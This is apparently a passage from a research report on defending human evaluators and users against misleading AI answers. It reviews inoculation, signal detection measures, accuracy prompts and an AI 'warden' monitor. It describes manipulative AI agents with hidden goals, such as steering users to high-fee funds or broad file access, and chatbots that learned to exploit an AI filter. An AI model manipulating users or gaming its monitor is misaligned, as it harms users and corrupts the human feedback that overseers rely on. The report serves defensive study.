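McPhedran and colleagues found that *inoculation* worked better than tags. Inoculation exposes people to a weak version of a misleading argument, together with a refutation, so that they can resist stronger versions. The psychologist William McGuire developed the method in 1961 by analogy with vaccination.

According to Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, an inoculation combines a forewarning that makes people feel their views are under threat with a weakened dose of misinformation and its refutation. Early researchers prepared people for particular arguments. Because nobody can predict every false claim that someone will meet online, later work has concentrated on techniques that many false claims share. In the online game *Bad News*, for example,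 players act as misinformation creators and learn six common strategies by using them.

Roozenbeek and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds, each covering one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating or personal attacks. The examples were humorous and non-political. In the laboratory, people watched one of these videos or a neutral one, then judged ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique being tested.

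The videos clearly helped people recognise the techniques, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations in the first five studies. They had a smaller effect on how well people told trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones, at 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations, and for the scapegoating video that effect could have been due to chance.

The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, and about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some viewers received a single question about which technique a headline used. In total, 22,632 people answered, including a comparison group that had not seen the videos. Viewers did significantly better than the comparison group, but the effect size (*h* = 0.09) corresponds to at most 4.5 percentage points and fell just short of the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest.

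An evaluator needs to recognise false answers, which is a different skill from recognising a manipulation technique. Roozenbeek and colleagues wrote their manipulative posts to use a technique clearly, and the posts did not have to be false. An AI's wrong answer may use none of these techniques. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information, it misled people mostly by leaving out context. The flawed programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment contained no personal attacks or scapegoating.

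Evaluators have one advantage over people on social media, because their task is to judge. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, note that inoculation helps people recognize manipulation techniques when researchers ask about them directly, but that people may not notice the same techniques on their own while scrolling. An annotator who is told to look for a technique is closer to someone being asked directly.

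Annotators might need to repeat inoculation training. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, a five-day game improved people's ability to recognise misinformation, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up. Knowledge about persuasion helped to explain the improvement, while feeling threatened did not. If this holds for annotators, their training should teach them how misleading answers work and needn't alarm them.

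### Better judgement or more suspicion

Critics of inoculation games argue that the games make players more suspicious of everything, but no better at telling true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested this with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to separate better judgement from greater suspicion. In this theory, each news item seems true to some degree, and a person calls it true if it passes her cut-off. Her judgement improves when true and false items differ more in how true they seem. If she only raises her cut-off, she calls more items false, including true ones.

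A common measure of the distance between true and false items is

$$d' = z(\text{share of true items called true}) - z(\text{share of false items called true})$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the evaluators in the first example, who approved 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, *d′* is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. After the warning, with approval rates of 70% and 30%, it is 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05.

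By this measure, the warning made their judgement slightly worse, although the gap in approval stayed at 40 points. If they had only raised their cut-off until they approved 70% of right answers, they would have approved just 22% of wrong ones, and the gap would have grown to 48 points without any improvement in judgement. The approval gap is the relevant measure when a model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but *d′* is the better guide for comparisons between two answers, which don't depend on the cut-off.

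Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, with a method that uses many cut-offs and needs fewer assumptions than *d′*. When the true and false news items were comparable, the games did not improve players' ability to tell them apart, and players called more items of both kinds false.

Later experiments supported this criticism. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports four attempts to repeat an earlier study, this time with more true items. The game reduced belief in false tweets, as before, but it reduced belief in true tweets by the same or almost the same amount. The paper also explains how an unlucky choice of test items can make general suspicion look like skill at telling true from false. If the false tweets seem true at first and the true ones already seem doubtful, people who become more suspicious will mainly lower their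 belief in the false ones.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated an Indian study that had reported that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing the game. In the original study, everyone judged one set of headlines before playing and a different set afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues varied which set came first and found no significant improvement.

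Defenders of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general. Two members of the team, Lewandowsky and van der Linden, had helped create the YouTube videos.

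The larger analysis is stronger evidence on whether inoculation can improve discrimination at all, because it includes far more people and methods. But the problem of test items remains, since pooling studies can't correct a fault they share. Results for true items have varied even in research that supports the games. In one of two experiments in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, *Bad News* lowered belief in one set of real news items and raised belief in another.

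Nobody seems to have tested inoculation on evaluators of AI answers, who would face yet another set of items. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes courses in which students encounter weakened forms of AI failure, such as invented references or unearned agreement, and learn when to check. Komissarov says the application to AI is empirically untested and offers only informal observations from his own teaching.

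Inoculation for annotators could use real answers that had fooled their colleagues, with each error explained. This would teach them to recognize the tricks a model has actually learned, but the training would need updating as the model learned new ones.

### Accuracy prompts and lessons in how AI works

An *accuracy prompt* is a reminder to think about whether something is true. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite a study in which such prompts led Twitter users to share more links from high-quality news sources. The prompts can work without teaching people anything, because people sometimes share stories they would have doubted if they had stopped to think.

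A prompt to consider accuracy might similarly help an annotator who prefers the friendlier of two answers but suspects it is wrong, though not one who believes it is right. It could even strengthen annotators' preference for confident wording if they take confidence as a sign of accuracy. Sharing a news link is a different task from rating an AI's answer, so the evidence applies only loosely to annotators.

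*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer intervention that teaches people how AI systems learn. The 274 participants either watched a video about the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The players predicted words, imitated example answers, and then chose between two replies to earn a higher reward, as a model does in RLHF. They also saw examples of manipulative and emotional appeals.

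Afterwards, each person talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means, and the third recommended hotels while promoting certain "featured" ones. The payments were imaginary. Players had 42% lower odds of doing what the agent wanted, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 37%. The result was barely statistically significant.

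Success rates fell for all three agents, including the one making an honest request for charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson seems to build a general resistance that does not distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. They find it hopeful that, among those who paid, players gave more to the charity and less to the agent that wanted money for itself than the comparison group did, and that players rated the hotel agent as more truthful. But the groups who paid were small, and the higher truthfulness rating is evidence that players could tell honesty from manipulation only if the hotel agent was in fact truthful.

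The players reported knowing more about AI, but this did not explain their resistance to persuasion. People who scored higher on the questionnaire were not significantly harder to persuade. A company that tested its annotators' knowledge of AI after similar training might therefore learn little about whether the training had improved their ratings.

### A second AI that advises the user

Warnings and games prepare people in general terms, before they know what an AI will tell them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues tested advice that arrives during the conversation. A second model, the *warden*, reads the exchange and can send the person a private note after each message, but it can't block or change anything. For example, one note said that a website project didn't require access to the person's whole home folder.

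Each of 120 people made four decisions with the help of an AI. The AI had a hidden goal in two decisions, chosen at random, and was honest in the other two. Half the design included a warden. The table shows how much the warden reduced the manipulative AI's success.

| Decision | The manipulative AI's goal | Reduction in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 |
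| File access | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 |
| Board pitch | A riskier plan with a worse expected result | 38 |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 (could be chance) |

Overall, the manipulative AI got its way in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden also made people less likely to take the right decision with an honest AI, by 8.6 percentage points. If these decisions were approvals, false ones would have fallen by 35.0 points and correct ones by 8.6, so discrimination would have risen by

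$$35.0 - 8.6 = 26.4 \text{ points}$$

This is a large improvement by the measure that matters for training. The warden is the only defence described here that has been tested in a way that allows this calculation for AI advice. But Wachowiak and colleagues planned the honest conversations as an exploratory check, and 120 people is a small sample for four very different decisions. Nobody made the decisions without AI help, so it is unclear how many people would have chosen the manipulative AI's option anyway.

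The warden sometimes mistook honest advice for manipulation. In the hiring task, it flagged an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it flagged an honest AI's focus on the best average return as possible manipulation. Some false alarms did little damage. People who hesitated to share a folder with an honest coding assistant usually offered to send it the specific files instead.

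For users, the value of a warden depends on how common manipulation is. If every wrong decision is equally costly and a share *m* of conversations is manipulative, the warden prevents more mistakes than it causes when

$$35.0\,m > 8.6\,(1 - m)$$

which requires *m* to be above about 20%. If only one conversation in a hundred were manipulative, the warden would prevent 0.35 mistakes per hundred conversations and cause 8.5. Users might still want it for decisions in which manipulation would be far more costly than a missed opportunity. The calculation for training is different, because the improvement in discrimination doesn't depend on how common manipulation is.

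Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which other language models played the user. The manipulative AI succeeded in 34.7% of the main set, and in 13.5% when the warden was no more capable than the model it protected. A warden as capable as the manipulator lowered the rate only a little further, to 10.8%. If people responded the same way, developers could protect evaluators with a warden weaker than the model under evaluation.

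The warden's explanations seemed to matter. In a smaller set of simulations, the manipulative AI's success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its suspicion than when it could send only a fixed alert. An instruction to be sceptical, which resembles a general warning, also worked fairly well, but several wardens did better. These comparisons may not hold for people, because the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real users did.

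### Wardens and critics

A warden looks mainly for manipulation, but an evaluator is more often at risk from an answer that is wrong without being manipulative. For example, a chatbot might politely tell a homeowner that her kitchen wall isn't load-bearing and give a plausible reason. A warden would find no pressure or flattery there, but an AI *critic*, which looks for errors in an answer, might object that nobody has checked which way the joists run.

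AI critics have already helped people find errors, and Elasky and colleagues' experiments suggest that critics work best when they are better than the judge and the judge tests their claims. An evaluator can test a specific objection about the joists more easily than a warden's claim that an adviser is "steering" her.

Both methods can also shift the problem to the second AI. Participants trusted the warden, rating it 3.9 out of 5 on average. An evaluator who simply follows the warden gives the reward model the warden's judgement, labelled as human feedback. Training might then favour answers that the warden fails to flag. This concern is realistic because Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to exploit what an AI filter let through, but the warden study did not train a model against its warden.

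### Annotators, users and experts

None of these studies trained a model on feedback from people who had received the defence, so the judgements below are based on both the studies' evidence and what each kind of evaluator knows and can check.

| Defence | Paid annotators | Users | Expert judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Probably weak, since it applies equally to every answer | Reduces political persuasion; effect on honest advice untested | Untested |
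| AI label | No use, because they already know | Little effect on persuasion | No use, because they already know |
| Inoculation | Promising with real examples of misleading answers; untested | Improves recognition of techniques; untested on AI answers | Probably most useful outside their field; untested |
| Accuracy prompt | May help those who already suspect an error; untested on AI answers | Same | Probably little gain, since accuracy is already their task; untested |
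| Warden | Better suited to long conversations than single answers; untested | Strong effect in one small study, with false alarms | Untested |
| Critic | Promising if they can check its claims | Limited by what they can check | Most promising within their field |

Annotators are the easiest group to protect, because their employer controls their instructions, time and tools, and can test a defence before relying on it. A company could give a random half of its annotators a course or a critic, mix answers of known quality into everyone's work, and compare how well the two groups tell right answers from wrong ones. If annotators normally approve 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, detecting a ten-point increase in that gap would take roughly 650 judgements of right answers and 650 of wrong ones in each group, or about 2,600 in total. It would take more if annotators differed greatly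 from one another. This is a small experiment by industry standards, but the wrong answers used in the test would have to resemble the model's most convincing mistakes.

Users are harder to reach. A company can show them a warning, but people who see the same warning every day may stop reading it, and a course would reach only those who chose to take it. Protecting users from manipulation is worthwhile even if their ratings don't improve. When the outcome later becomes clear, asking users to rate the response again seems a better way to improve ratings than making them suspicious beforehand.

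Experts already have much of the knowledge that the other defences try to supply. Within her field, a structural engineer needs help finding the one faulty step in a long calculation more than she needs protection from a fluent explanation, and she can quickly dismiss objections that a critic has invented. Her time is expensive, though, so a critic that raises many false alarms could cost more than it saves. Outside her field, she needs the same help as an annotator does.
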